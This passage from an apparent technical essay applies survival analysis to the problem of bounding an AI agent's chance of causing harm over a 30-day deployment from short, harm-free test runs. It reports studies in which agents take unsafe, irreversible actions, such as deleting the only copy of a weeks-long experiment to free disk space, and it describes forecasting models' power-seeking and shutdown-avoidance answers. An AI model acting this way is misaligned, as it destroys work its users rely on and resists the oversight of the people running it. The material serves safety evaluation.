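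The evidence does not show that an immune fraction is generally the best assumption. In the ipilimumab trial, the Weibull curve with an immune fraction predicted 11.1% survival at five years for patients who received only chemotherapy, but 8.1% was observed. The case studies also involve treatments that did produce many long-term survivors, and researchers employed or funded by the manufacturers took part in several of them. A wider comparison, *Assessing the Performance of Alternative Methods for Estimating Long-Term Survival Benefit* (2024), found that 184 of 271 immunotherapy extrapolations underestimated later survival. It still advises against fitting curves with an immune fraction to early data, because the results were unreliable. It suggests log-normal and log-logistic curves as a practical choice, although the log-normal prediction for avelumab was 10 percentage points too low.

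The AI developer's extrapolation is harder than any of these. By the end of the early follow-up, about 40% of the lymphoma patients and half of the avelumab patients had died. Analysts could therefore at least estimate the early hazard, whereas the developer's 1,000 clean runs contain no harm. The developer also has to extrapolate further, because a 30-day deployment is ten times as long as a 72-hour run, while the predictions in the table covered at most four times the length of the early follow-up.

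Most immunotherapy predictions were too pessimistic because the hazard fell more than the curves allowed. If an AI agent's hazard rises instead, a curve that misses the rise will make the agent look safer than it is.

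## Does an AI agent's rate of failure rise or fall during a run?

Harm is too rare in AI tests to show how its hazard changes during a run. Ordinary failure is common, so researchers have studied its hazard instead, mostly using METR's records of AI agents attempting tasks of different lengths. Early work found a constant hazard, later work found a falling one, and the most recent work found signs of a rising one in some leading models.

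### From a constant hazard to a falling one

In *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2025) proposed that an agent is equally likely to fail in every minute of a task. As in METR's time horizons, the minutes measure how long the task would take a person. This constant hazard would arise if a task consisted of many steps in a row, each with the same chance of ending the attempt. Each agent would then have a half-life. An agent with a half-life of one hour would succeed at half of one-hour tasks and a quarter of two-hour tasks.

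Ord compared this idea with METR's results on 170 tasks in software engineering, cybersecurity, reasoning and machine learning. If the hazard is constant, the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time is 0.32 times the length at which it succeeds 50% of the time. METR estimated these lengths at 15 and 59 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered within the margin of error. His curve fitted about as well as METR's log-logistic curve, which has one more adjustable number, but he did not compare them formally. People did better on long tasks than a constant hazard predicts. They succeeded on about half of the tasks that were an hour and a half long, from which a constant hazard would predict about 6% success at 12 hours, but their actual rate was above 20%.

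In January 2026, Gus Hamilton fitted Weibull curves to METR's data. The shape parameter k was between about 0.6 and 0.9 for leading AI models and 0.37 for people, which implies that the hazard, or rate of failure, falls during a task for both. In February, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord abandoned the assumption of a constant hazard because k was significantly below 1 for every model.

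Suppose two agents each succeed at half of all one-hour tasks, but one has a constant hazard (k = 1) and the other a falling hazard (k = 0.6). The agent with the falling hazard does better on longer tasks, succeeding at 6% of ten-hour tasks compared with 0.1% for the other. But it does worse on shorter tasks. Its success rate reaches 99% only on tasks of at most 3 seconds, compared with 52 seconds for the agent with the constant hazard. Ord warned that such figures are very uncertain. METR's log-logistic curve fits slightly better than the Weibull curve, and its estimate of the 99% task length is 20 times as long.

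### A falling average without safer deployments

These curves compare different tasks. METR recorded whether an agent succeeded at a five-minute task and at a five-hour task, but the curves don't use the time at which a run failed. If tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, the average hazard can fall even when the hazard within every task is constant. Ord raised this possibility in 2025 for the human results, which combine people of different ability.

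The same thing can happen with deployments. Suppose half of a company's deployments do risky work and have a constant hazard of 0.1 harms a day, while the other half have a constant hazard of 0.001. The average hazard starts at 0.0505 a day. After 30 days, 5% of the risky deployments are still free of harm, compared with 97% of the safe ones. Risky deployments then make up only 5% of the survivors, so the average hazard among survivors is about 0.006 a day. The average has fallen by almost 90%, although no deployment has become safer.

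The average hazard can fall even while the hazard of every deployment rises. If each hazard grew by 1% a day, the average after 30 days among deployments that had not yet caused harm would be about 0.005, slightly lower than with constant hazards. The risky deployments would cause harm sooner, so fewer of them would remain in the average.

*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* shows how pooling results across models can hide differences between them. Its agents could claim a small reward at any time or wait 20 steps for a larger one. Across all eight models, 6.2% of agents took the small reward at the first step, and the risk of taking it was low after that. But some models had a nearly constant risk at each step, and two had a second peak later in the run.

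A company with 1,000 deployments like those in the example would use the fleet's average curve to plan for incidents. It should expect about 490 to cause harm in the first 30 days, and about 38 of the other 510 to do so in the next 30. The same curve is right for a single deployment if nobody knows which kind it is. After 30 days without harm, such a deployment has a 95% chance of being a safe one, so its risk for the next day is about 0.6%. Both uses assume that the mix of deployments stays the same.

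The company needs to know how a deployment's own hazard changes to decide whether to restart it. If the company mistook the fleet's curve for the curve of each deployment, it might avoid restarts because it believed that deployments become safer with age. In this example, a restart makes no difference. A deployment known to be risky still has a hazard of 0.1 a day after 30 days without harm.

### What repeated runs can reveal

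Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that the curve across tasks can't establish that the hazard falls within a task. In Zhao's model, each task has a cumulative hazard of Z × (t/s)^k, where t is the time a person needs, s sets the scale, k is the shape parameter within a task, and Z is the task's difficulty, which varies. Differences in difficulty can lower the shape of the average curve below k but can't raise it above k. A Weibull curve with a shape of 0.6 across tasks is therefore compatible with any k of 0.6 or more, including a constant hazard (k = 1) and a rising one (k = 2). When Zhao simulated tasks with a constant hazard and varying difficulty, the curve fitted across tasks had a shape of 0.53.

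How often two runs of the same task both succeed shows how much the tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose an agent succeeds in half of its runs on one-hour tasks. Two runs of the same task would both succeed 25% of the time if all the tasks were equally hard, but 50% of the time if half were trivial and the rest impossible.

Zhao uses this rate to estimate k. One run of a task succeeds with probability exp(−Z(t/s)^k), and two independent runs both succeed with probability exp(−2Z(t/s)^k). The second run doubles the cumulative hazard, which has the same effect as making the task 2^(1/k) times as long. This equivalence holds for every Z, so it also holds for the average over all tasks.

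For example, suppose two runs both succeed 40% of the time on one-hour tasks. The analyst then looks for the task length at which a single run succeeds 40% of the time:

- If it is two hours, k is 1 and the hazard is constant.
- If it is four hours, k is 0.5 and the hazard falls.
- If it is about 1.4 hours, k is 2 and the hazard rises.

The comparison is useful even if the hazard doesn't follow a Weibull curve. If the average hazard since the start of a task never rises, the second length must be at least twice the first. A second length less than twice the first is therefore evidence that this average rises at some point.

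### The reanalysis of METR's runs

Zhao applied this method to two public releases of METR's data, with about 64,000 different runs in all. In the analyses that Zhao treats as evidence, no model's 95% interval for k was entirely below 1, so none of these analyses supports a falling hazard. They don't rule one out either, because many of the intervals include values both above and below 1.

An interval that lies entirely above 1 suggests a rising hazard, and the table counts the leading models with such an interval. Zhao defines a leading model as one that succeeds at least half the time on tasks that take people 100 minutes.

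| Runs and tasks compared | Older release | Newer release |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs of runs | 5 of 5 | 9 of 10 |
| Only pairs of runs from different batches | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| All pairs, only tasks with measured human times | 3 of 5 | 0 of 10 |
| All pairs, only tasks with estimated human times | No result | 0 of 6 |

For GPT-5, pairs from different batches give a k of about 3.3 (interval 1.9 to 8.1) in the older release and about 2.2 (interval 1.2 to 4.4) in the newer one.

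Comparing different batches guards against faults shared by runs that started together, such as a server problem. Those runs would tend to succeed or fail together, so the tasks would seem to differ more than they do and the estimate of k would be too high. Zhao found no clear sign of such faults, but the check would often miss a moderate effect.

The newer release shows a rising hazard only when measured and estimated human times are combined. This may be partly because smaller sets of tasks usually produce wider intervals. Zhao suggests other possible causes, errors in the human times and a mix of tasks that changes with length, but the data don't show whether either is responsible.

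To interpret these results as evidence about the hazard within a task, one has to make several assumptions:

- Runs of the same task in different batches are independent and equally likely to succeed.
- The distribution of difficulty, Z, is the same for short and long tasks.
- METR's choice of which tasks to repeat and which crashed runs to exclude doesn't distort the comparison.
- Any change in the mix of task types with length doesn't distort it either.
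- The success rate across tasks follows a log-logistic curve.
- The first hour of a two-hour task has the same hazard as a one-hour task.

METR's data don't verify any of these assumptions, and can't be used to test the last one because no task appears at two lengths. If that assumption is false, a k above 1 may mean only that difficulty for an AI agent grows faster than the time a person needs. Zhao also calculated each interval separately, without correcting for the large number of intervals.

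For o3 and GPT-5, two leading models in the older release, the curve across tasks suggests that the failure rate rises during a run. The curve's hazard starts at zero and increases at first, which can't happen in Zhao's model if the hazard within each task is constant or falling. But this evidence is weak because Zhao gives no uncertainty interval for the number that determines this shape.

### Errors and recovery, step by step

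Researchers can avoid the assumption about task length by tracking accuracy within a single task as it gets longer. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on a long series of easy additions. At each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number in a list and added that number to a running total. Most models were almost perfect on the first turn, but their accuracy per turn fell as the run went on. Even the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake.

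To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with a history that contained a chosen share of errors. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Because the researchers chose the errors, differences in task difficulty can't explain this result. Larger models handled a long history better but still made more mistakes after seeing their own errors. However, versions of Qwen3 that reason before answering were as accurate after a history of wrong answers as after a correct one, so a rising hazard is not inevitable, at least in this simple task.

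*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,518 runs of more realistic work in software engineering, computer use and science. In software engineering, the next step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% after a wrong one. Part of this difference may arise because hard tasks produce many errors, even if no error causes the next.

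Even if each error made the next more likely, the error rate could level off. If the chance of an error depended only on whether the previous step was wrong, the share of wrong steps in software engineering would rise from 3.0% to 4.8% within a few steps and then stay there, because agents usually take a correct step soon after a wrong one.

A correct next step doesn't always undo an earlier mistake, though. Rahman and colleagues found that agents solved the task in only 30.5% of the runs in which they made at least one mistake. The share was 72% in software engineering, where failing tests and error messages help agents correct their work, but 19% in computer use. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, similarly reports that runs tend either to go well or to derail badly, and that researchers can't yet reliably predict what triggers a derailment.

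Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In the runs where they could measure it, the error that caused the failure typically appeared 18% of the way through and became visible much later. An agent or a tool noticed something wrong in 31% of the 95 runs, but no response completely removed the error. The sample contains only failures, so it can't show how often agents recover. The labels also came from an AI model, though its choice of the first error was within one step of a human label in 59% of the runs that had one.

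The same paper uses a simple model to show why recovery matters. Each run starts without errors and has a 3% chance per step of picking one up. A run with an error has a 5% chance per step of failing permanently. The hazard is therefore zero at the first step and rises as more runs carry errors. The table shows the result of watching ten steps and assuming a constant hazard to predict the failure rate after 100.

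| Chance per step of removing an error | Failures within 10 steps | Predicted failures within 100 steps | Actual failures within 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.5% | 43% | 89% |
| 25% | 3.2% | 28% | 36% |

Without recovery, the hazard keeps rising long after the ten-step test, and the prediction is less than half the true figure. With recovery, the hazard levels off after about ten steps, so the prediction is much closer. The percentages are illustrative, and Wang and colleagues did not estimate them from real runs.

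### From task failure to harm

Whether an agent fails at its task is a separate question from whether it does harm. None of the 95 failed runs changed a shared or outside system. But Rahman and colleagues found 65 unsafe actions in their runs, including some in runs that graders had scored as successful. In one case, an agent short of disk space deleted the only copy of an experiment that had taken weeks. Three-quarters of the unsafe actions were irreversible, and many came late in long runs, when agents deleted files to free up space. This pattern is a reason to worry that the hazard of harm rises during a run, but 65 actions are too few to estimate how the hazard changes over time, and the two AI judges often disagreed about which actions were unsafe.

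Another difference is that Ord, Hamilton and Zhao measure time by how long a person would need for the task, while the developer's 30 days are calendar time. An agent that waits a day for an email does almost no work, but its login credentials are a day closer to expiring and attackers have had another day to find it. Converting a hazard per human-minute into a hazard per hour of deployment would require assumptions about how much work the agent does in an hour and which harms depend on that work.

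The runs are also short. Those in software engineering and computer use averaged about 30 steps, and the longest had 200. An agent that takes one step a minute completes 200 steps in 3 hours and 20 minutes, and 43,200 in a 30-day deployment.

A developer who used a k from this research anyway could get very different limits from the same 1,000 clean runs. The 95% upper limit on the chance of harm within 30 days would be about 1.2% with the k of 0.6 that Ord accepted, and about 38% with Zhao's estimate of 2.2 for GPT-5.

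## Which weaker assumptions about the hazard still give a bound?

The limits of 1.2% and 38% both assume that the whole curve follows a Weibull formula. A developer can assume less and still get a bound, but which assumption is useful depends on the claim. The developer can limit the chance of harm after hour 72 by assuming a maximum rate at which the hazard can rise. A guarantee that harm will have appeared by some date instead requires a lower limit on the hazard, because a hazard that keeps falling can delay harm indefinitely.

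### An average hazard that never rises

The average hazard from the start of a run to time t is H(t)/t. Suppose the developer assumes only that this average never rises. The average over 720 hours is then no higher than the average over 72, so H(720) is at most 10 × H(72). Since S(t) = exp(−H(t)), it follows that S(720) is at least S(72)^10. For any time t after the longest follow-up, τ, the rule is

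S(t) ≥ S(τ)^(t/τ).

After 1,000 clean runs, S(72) is at least 0.99701 with 95% confidence, so the 30-day risk is at most 1 − 0.99701^10 = 2.95%. A constant hazard gives the same figure because it is the worst case the assumption allows. A developer who assumed an exponential curve can therefore use this weaker assumption instead and get the same limit.

Reliability engineers have reasoned this way since the 1960s. In *Tolerance and Confidence Limits for Classes of Distributions Based on Failure Rate*, Barlow and Proschan (1966) worked with classes of distributions defined by how the failure rate behaves rather than by a particular formula.

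If the assumption holds for every type of deployment, it also holds for any mixture of them, so deployments can differ in unknown ways. Each type's survival to hour 720 is at least the tenth power of its survival to hour 72, and an average of tenth powers is at least the tenth power of the average. The assumption also allows the hazard to rise for a while, as long as it stays below its average so far.

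Assuming that the hazard itself never rises can sometimes give a much lower limit than assuming only that its average since the start of the run never rises. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 runs cause harm in the first 24 hours and none do in the next 48. If only the average can't rise, a run that is harm-free at hour 72 has up to about a 23% chance of causing harm by hour 720, with 95% confidence. If the hazard itself can't rise, then after hour 72 it stays at or below its average between hours 24 and 72, when 980 runs caused no harm, and the limit is about 4%. The evaluators have to choose the 24-hour point before they see the results, because picking the period with the least harm afterwards would make the limit too low.

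Safeguards that back each other up can violate both versions of the assumption. Suppose an agent causes harm once a permission check and a monitor have both failed. They fail independently at the same constant rate, and nobody repairs either one during the run. Early in a run both usually still work, so the hazard of harm starts at zero and rises. If the chance of harm within 72 hours is 0.30%, the chance within 720 hours is 18.5%, more than six times the limit of 2.95%.

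### A limit on how far the hazard can rise

A developer who can't rule out a rise may still be able to limit its size. With 95% confidence, H(72) is at most 0.0030, which puts a ceiling of 0.0030/72, or about 0.00004 harms per hour, on the average hazard during the test. Suppose the hazard after hour 72 is at most Γ times this ceiling. The remaining 648 hours are nine times as long as the test, so

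H(720) ≤ 0.0030 × (1 + 9Γ).

The limit on the 30-day risk is again 2.95% with Γ = 1, and it rises to 12.9% with Γ = 5 and 24% with Γ = 10.

The clean record doesn't favour any of these values, so a developer would find it hard to defend a single choice. Reporting the Γ at which the decision changes is more informative. To find this value, the developer sets the highest acceptable 30-day risk and solves the formula for Γ.

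| Highest acceptable 30-day risk | Γ at which the decision flips, 1,000 clean runs | Γ at which the decision flips, 10,000 clean runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.26 | 3.6 |
| 5% | 1.8 | 19 |
| 10% | 3.8 | 39 |

A developer who accepts a 5% risk could then report that the 1,000 runs support deployment as long as the later hazard stays below 1.8 times the ceiling. A critic who expects a threefold rise could dispute that assumption directly. For a 1% risk, the hazard would have to settle at about a quarter of the ceiling, and the developer would need a positive reason to expect that. Extra runs lower the ceiling, which leaves more room for the hazard to rise, but they do not extend a distribution-free bound.

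The formula depends only on the average hazard between hours 72 and 720, so a Weibull curve with shape parameter k = 2 corresponds to Γ = 11, and Zhao's estimate of k = 2.2 for GPT-5's task failures corresponds to Γ = 17.5. Either value would rule out deployment at every risk level in the table after 1,000 clean runs, but would allow it at 5% after 10,000. The true hazard during the test may also be well below the ceiling. If it is a tenth of the ceiling, it could rise 18-fold before the decision at 5% became wrong.

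New permissions can invalidate any chosen Γ. An agent that gains the right to make payments on day 20 could not have misdirected a payment before then, so its first 72 hours provide no evidence of how high that hazard will be. If the developer knows the date in advance, it can bound the risk from payments separately. If other evidence limits that risk to 2%, and Γ = 1 gives a bound of 2.95% for all other harm, the total risk is at most 4.95%, or about 5%.

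### An average hazard that never falls

Guaranteeing a minimum probability that harm has occurred by time t requires an upper bound on S(t) rather than a lower one. If the average hazard up to time t never falls as t increases, S(t) ≤ S(τ)^(t/τ) for every t after τ.

Suppose exactly 20% of a riskier agent's runs cause harm within 72 hours, so S(72) = 0.8. S(t) must then have dropped to 0.1 by the time 0.8^(t/72) equals 0.1, which happens at t = 72 × ln(0.1)/ln(0.8) = 743 hours. This is a 90% upper bound on the time to harm. If the 20% is an estimate from 1,000 runs, the true share could be as low as 18%, which would raise the bound to about 840 hours.

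The bound is sensitive to the assumed floor on the hazard. If the hazard after hour 72 could drop to half its earlier average, the bound would rise from 743 hours to about 1,410. If it could drop to a tenth, the bound would rise to about 6,800 hours.

The bound is less useful for safer agents. If three runs in 1,000 cause harm and we treat that share as exact, the upper bound on the time by which 90% of runs will have caused harm is 55,000 hours, or more than six years. A test with no harm gives no upper bound, because the hazard could stay at zero forever and still meet the assumption that it never falls.

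The floor is also a stronger assumption than it may appear, because it means that if an agent can cause harm, every run of it eventually will. The floor can also fail when deployments are mixed, as the earlier example of risky and safe deployments showed.

A faulty installation is enough to violate the assumption. Suppose one installation in five has a misconfigured tool that causes harm within 72 hours, and the others never cause harm. Harm would occur in 20% of test runs by then, and the 743-hour bound would be wrong for the other 80%. Evaluators might notice the problem if most of the harms came early, because the average hazard would then fall during the test.

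### An immune fraction

Most developers expect nearly all runs to stay harmless however long they last. A model with an immune fraction, π, allows for this. The time to harm then matters only for the other, susceptible runs, which eventually cause harm.

Let q be the share of eventual harms that occur within the follow-up. The chance that a run causes harm within 72 hours is (1 − π) × q, which is at most 0.30% after 1,000 clean runs. The chance that a run ever causes harm is therefore at most 0.30%/q. If at least half of eventual harms occur within 72 hours, that limit is 0.60% for a deployment of any length. If only 1% do, it is 30%. A lower bound on q gives a useful limit even when no run has caused harm during testing, provided the developer has evidence for q.

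A short test makes the immune fraction look too large because some runs that have caused no harm when it ends are susceptible and will cause harm later. If 20% of runs cause harm by hour 72, the survival curve ends at 80%. That could fit 80% of runs being immune with q at 100%, or no runs being immune with q at 20%. *A Tutorial for Evaluating Cure Model Appropriateness* (Mudunkotuwa, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of six cancer trials, each at two lengths of follow-up. In models with an immune fraction, the early estimates of average survival could differ meaningfully from the later ones, in an unpredictable direction.

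Immunity also has to be permanent. An agent that is harmless with its original tools may become harmful when its operator adds a new one, and the estimate of π from the old configuration then no longer applies.

### Extrapolating the tail

If a test has recorded some harms, analysts can try to estimate how many more are to come from how quickly new ones become rarer late in the test. Escobar-Bach and Van Keilegom (2018), in *Non-parametric cure rate estimation under insufficient follow-up using extremes*, do this with extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. They assume no formula for the whole curve, only that at late times the share of susceptible cases that have not yet had the event falls by the same factor whenever the elapsed time doubles. This describes a heavy tail, in which a few events come very late.

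For example, suppose harm has occurred in 8% of runs by hour 18, 16% by hour 36 and 20% by hour 72. The share grew by 8 percentage points in the first doubling of time and by 4 in the second. If each further doubling adds half as much as the one before, the remaining increases are 2, 1, 0.5 and so on, which add up to 4. Harm will then eventually occur in 24% of runs, so the immune fraction is 76%, not the 80% of runs that were still free of harm at hour 72.

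*Nonparametric estimation of conditional cure models for heavy-tailed distributions* (Escobar-Bach and Van Keilegom, 2019) extends the survival curve itself beyond the follow-up and lets it depend on a description of each case. In the example, the paper's formula gives harm in 23.6% of runs by hour 720. It also implies that 90% of eventual harms come by hour 120. Evaluators can use this kind of upper bound to decide how long to watch.

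The calculation works only if the observed harms are becoming less frequent. If the share had grown by 4 points in both doublings, the sum would grow without limit. For the 1,000 clean runs, every increase is zero, so the method would have to divide zero by zero.

In simulations with 1,000 cases each, the 2018 method estimated the immune fraction well in most settings once follow-up reached about 60% of the time by which 95% of susceptible cases have had the event. The required share ranged from about 40% to 80%. By the 60% standard, a 72-hour test is long enough only if 95% of eventual harms occur within 120 hours. In the example, reaching 95% takes 240 hours, so the test covers only 30% of that time. The example still works because its numbers follow the assumed pattern exactly, but real harms may not follow it so early.

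The correction can be large in real data. Escobar-Bach and Van Keilegom applied the method to 26,301 women with advanced breast cancer, whose available records had been judged too short in an earlier study. Among white women with one subtype of the disease, the correction lowered the estimated immune fraction from 43% to 32%. It hardly changed the estimate for another subtype. Nobody knows the true fractions, so these results show how much the assumption affects the estimates but not how accurate the assumption is.

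More runs make such estimates less noisy but don't remove the error from short follow-up. Beirlant, Bladt and Van Keilegom (2025) point out in *Non-parametric cure models through extreme-value tail estimation* that no correction of this kind is guaranteed to approach the true fraction as the sample grows unless the follow-up grows too.

The answer also depends on the type of tail. *Testing for sufficient follow-up in censored survival data by using extremes* (Xie, Escobar-Bach and Van Keilegom, 2023) uses a formula for lighter tails that compares equal intervals of time instead of doublings. Suppose the record above also shows harm in 18.7% of runs by hour 54. The share grew by 2.7 points from hour 36 to hour 54 and by about half that, 1.3 points, from hour 54 to hour 72. If the growth keeps halving, the remaining increases add up to 1.3 points. With this formula, 21.3% of runs eventually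 cause harm, and 90% of those harms come before the test ends. Evaluators who assumed the lighter tail would stop at hour 72, while those who assumed the heavier one would continue until hour 120.

Data often can't settle the choice. Beirlant and colleagues write that a log-normal tail is hard to tell from a heavy one. Their method uses more of the late observations than earlier methods do, but many values of the immune fraction can still fit almost equally well, so they add a penalty that keeps the estimate close to the level at which the observed curve stops. That level overstates the immune fraction, so in a safety test the penalty pushes the estimate toward overstating safety.

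All these methods assume that later harms continue the pattern of earlier ones. Suppose the early harms come from misconfigured tools and die away within three days, but the agent also mishandles its first month-end closing. The tail of the early harms contains no information about the closing, so the forecast misses it, however regular the first three days looked.

### Tests for sufficient follow-up

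Statisticians call follow-up sufficient if it lasts at least until the latest time a susceptible case can have the event. Then q is 100%, and the end of the survival curve correctly estimates the immune fraction. Several tests are meant to check from the data whether follow-up is sufficient.

Maller, Resnick and Shemehsavar (2021), in *Exact and Asymptotic Tests for Sufficient Followup in Censored Survival Data*, analyse a test based on the gap between the last observed event and the end of follow-up. The test counts the other events in a window of the same length just before the last event. If events are still occurring when follow-up ends, the gap is usually short and the window contains few events. In large samples, the chance of counting k or more is then (3/4)^k, so about ten are enough to reject insufficient follow-up at roughly the 5% level.

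They illustrate the test with patients who had one type of brain cancer. The last recorded death came 435 months after diagnosis and the longest observation lasted 503 months, so the survival curve was flat for its final 68 months. Only three other patients died in the 68 months before the last death. If follow-up were too short, there would be a 42% chance of seeing at least that many deaths, so the flat stretch was weak evidence that the remaining patients were cured.

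The reasoning assumes that if follow-up is too short, susceptible cases keep having events right up to its end. This assumption can fail when there is a gap between harms. Suppose follow-up ends at hour 72, 100 runs cause harm in the first 20 hours, none do between hours 20 and 72, and every remaining run causes harm at hour 73, when its credentials expire. The flat stretch lasts 52 hours, so the window reaches back past hour 0 and contains the 99 harms before the last one. The test would almost certainly classify the follow-up as sufficient, wrongly.

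The test also assumes that follow-up times are spread out, but all 1,000 runs in the main example stop at hour 72. Maller and colleagues exclude records with no events from their analysis, so the test gives no information about such records.

Yuen and Musta (2024) use a weaker criterion in *Testing for sufficient follow-up in survival data with a cure fraction*. They call follow-up practically sufficient if only a small share of susceptible cases, such as 1%, have the event after follow-up ends. They assume that events among susceptible cases do not become more frequent over time in the tail, and the analyst must also name a time after which events are practically impossible. If more than 1% of these events were still to come before that time, the event rate at the end of follow-up would have to be at least a certain minimum. The test checks whether the observed rate is below that minimum.

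The minimum rate can be very low. Suppose 20% of runs cause harm by hour 72 and the evaluators are sure that no harm comes after hour 720. If 1% of eventual harms were still to come, they would make up at least 0.2% of all runs, spread over the remaining 648 hours, or about one harm per 1,000 runs every 320 hours. Even if no harm occurred in the last 24 hours of the test, the evaluators would need about 40,000 runs to show with 95% confidence that the rate was lower. They could also miss a second group of harms that starts late, such as at a month-end closing, because it would violate the assumption.

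Follow-up may also be long enough for one kind of task and too short for another. Yuen, Musta and Van Keilegom (2025) extend the test to such groups in *Testing for sufficient follow-up in cure models with categorical covariates*. They find that requiring every group to pass is too conservative, because follow-up that is long enough would often fail the test.

Xie and colleagues instead presume that follow-up is sufficient unless the data contradict it. They compare the end of the survival curve with the estimate from the equal-interval formula and reject sufficiency if the gap is large. The test often misses insufficient follow-up in small samples, so a developer could pass it by running few trials. In simulations with a 30% immune fraction and a constant hazard among susceptible cases, the test detected insufficient follow-up in only 3% to 20% of samples with 400 cases, compared with 70%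 to 79% of samples with 1,800 cases.

Yuen and Musta consider it safer to presume that follow-up is insufficient when in doubt, because wrongly trusting a short study does more damage than wrongly distrusting a long one. But that presumption doesn't guarantee a low error rate. In Xie and colleagues' simulations, the test that Maller and colleagues analyse wrongly declared follow-up sufficient in 9% to 21% of samples, instead of the intended 5%.

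A shorter record can appear to give stronger evidence of an immune fraction than a longer one. Mudunkotuwa and colleagues found little support for an immune fraction in 48 transplant patients followed for up to 1.6 years. When they cut the same data off at one year, both the plot and the calculations supported it. They had chosen one year because active monitoring ended then, and they suspected that later reports were less reliable. AI developers would face the same difficulty if they combined closely watched sandbox runs with ordinary usage logs.

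In *A parametric framework for assessing and estimating sufficient follow-up time*, Silva-Resende, Alvares and colleagues (2026) use a Weibull curve with an immune fraction to calculate how much more follow-up is needed when a test is too short. For example, if susceptible runs have a constant hazard and take 40 hours on average to cause harm, 1% of them will not yet have caused harm after 184 hours, so a 72-hour test would need another 112 hours to reach that point. The calculation is useful for planning, but the required length depends on the late part of the curve, which is uncertain.

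### Rare responses among many queries

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) test extreme value theory more directly on AI systems, but for a different kind of extrapolation. They use a test of at most 1,000 queries to predict how a model will behave over many thousands.

Jones and colleagues get more information from each harmless answer than a simple count would. A model that refuses a dangerous request may still have a small chance of answering it on another try. The researchers estimate this chance for every test query, either from the probabilities that the model assigns to particular words or by sampling many answers. They then look at how the highest chance grows with the number of queries.

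If p is the highest chance of a harmful answer among n queries, their formula makes −ln(p) shrink by the same factor each time n grows tenfold. Suppose the riskiest of 100 queries has a 0.03% chance and the riskiest of 1,000 has a 1.8% chance, so −ln(p) halves from about 8 to about 4. If it keeps halving with each tenfold increase, the chance is 14% for the riskiest of 10,000 queries and 37% for the riskiest of 100,000. In practice, the researchers fit the line to the ten riskiest queries in the test.

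For their main experiment, they had a model write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 of these queries to forecast what would happen over larger sets, mostly of 10,000 to 90,000, then compared the forecasts with the actual results. The table shows the typical factor by which the forecasts were wrong, alongside the same figure for a simpler method that fits a log-normal curve to all the test queries.

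| Quantity forecast | Extreme value method | Log-normal method |
|---|---|---|
| Highest chance of a harmful answer to any one query | 50 | 250 |
| Share of queries above a chosen chance | 6 to 7 | 2,000 to 11,000 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer overall (from 1,000 test queries) | 20 | 320 |

A 20-fold or 50-fold error is large for a release decision, though much of this error is in very small probabilities, where the absolute error is small. For the highest probability, the extreme value forecast was within a factor of ten 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the log-normal method. The forecasts have no confidence limits, and each relies on ten queries, so a different test sample can change it considerably.

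The method also worked on behaviour that nobody was trying to provoke. Jones and colleagues gave a model up to 100,000 sets of standing instructions, such as those for a medical or sales assistant, and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. In cases where no instructions in the test had made the harmful option the likelier choice, forecasts of that option's highest probability over the larger set were wrong by 14 percentage points on average, compared with 18 for the log-normal method. Answers to such questions may differ from what an agent does in a real task.

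These forecasts extrapolate over the number of queries, not elapsed time. They assume that later queries come from the same population as the test queries, and the model answers each one separately. If a harm is late only because it is rare, running more queries is equivalent to running for more hours, and a tenfold extrapolation is well within the range that Jones and colleagues tested. But hour 500 of a continuous deployment does not come from the same population as the first 72 hours, because the agent's memory has grown and its credentials are older. Evaluators could repeat each sandbox task many times and forecast the riskiest of 100,000 tasks, but the forecast would still cover only harm within 72 hours.

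An attacker who studies each refusal and changes the next request would break the assumption even for short conversations. The queries in the main experiment were all written without access to the model's replies. Jones and colleagues leave attackers who adapt, and users who find new applications, to later work. They suggest drawing test queries from past usage or a small public trial, and note that a trial doesn't account for changes over time.

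## Can the design of the system or of the test replace a longer test?

A developer who assumes that the hazard won't rise much after hour 72 needs a reason, and the design of the agent or the test can sometimes supply one. The developer can restart the agent often, speed up the test, look for early signs of late harm, or use long records from earlier models. Each approach replaces an assumption about the hazard curve with an assumption about the system that engineers can at least partly check.

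### Restarting the agent every 72 hours

If the developer restarts the agent every 72 hours from the same saved state used to start every test run, a 30-day deployment consists of ten sessions, none longer than the test. With 95% confidence, the chance of harm in one session is at most 0.299%, however the risk varies within the session. The chance of harm across ten independent sessions is then at most 1 − (1 − 0.00299)^10 = 2.95%. Without independence, the bound rises only to 2.99%, the sum of the ten per-session bounds.

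The argument also assumes that the chance of harm in each session is no higher than in a test run, and that any harm occurs before the session that caused it ends. The first assumption fails if a restart leaves something from the earlier session in place. The agent whose login credentials expire at hour 73 is safe if every restart issues new ones, but otherwise the old credentials expire in the first hour of the second session.

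Many agents keep a memory between sessions because it makes them more useful. Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Remembering More, Risking More*, measured how this memory affects safety. They fed office assistants thousands of harmless messages and saved a copy of the memory after every 200. They then tested the assistants with each copy on the same 40 requests, without letting them store the requests. They counted a violation only if an assistant's memory led to an unsafe answer, such as a reply to one patient that included another's details, and the assistant answered the same request safely without the memory.

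The violation rate typically rose as the memory grew. In two invented workplaces, it reached 30% to 50% for memory systems that search widely through old material, but stayed flat, often at 10% to 20%, for a system that favours recent material. These rates are much higher than ordinary users would see, because the researchers chose requests that had caused violations in a pilot run. But the rate also rose on randomly chosen requests, and no attacker was involved.

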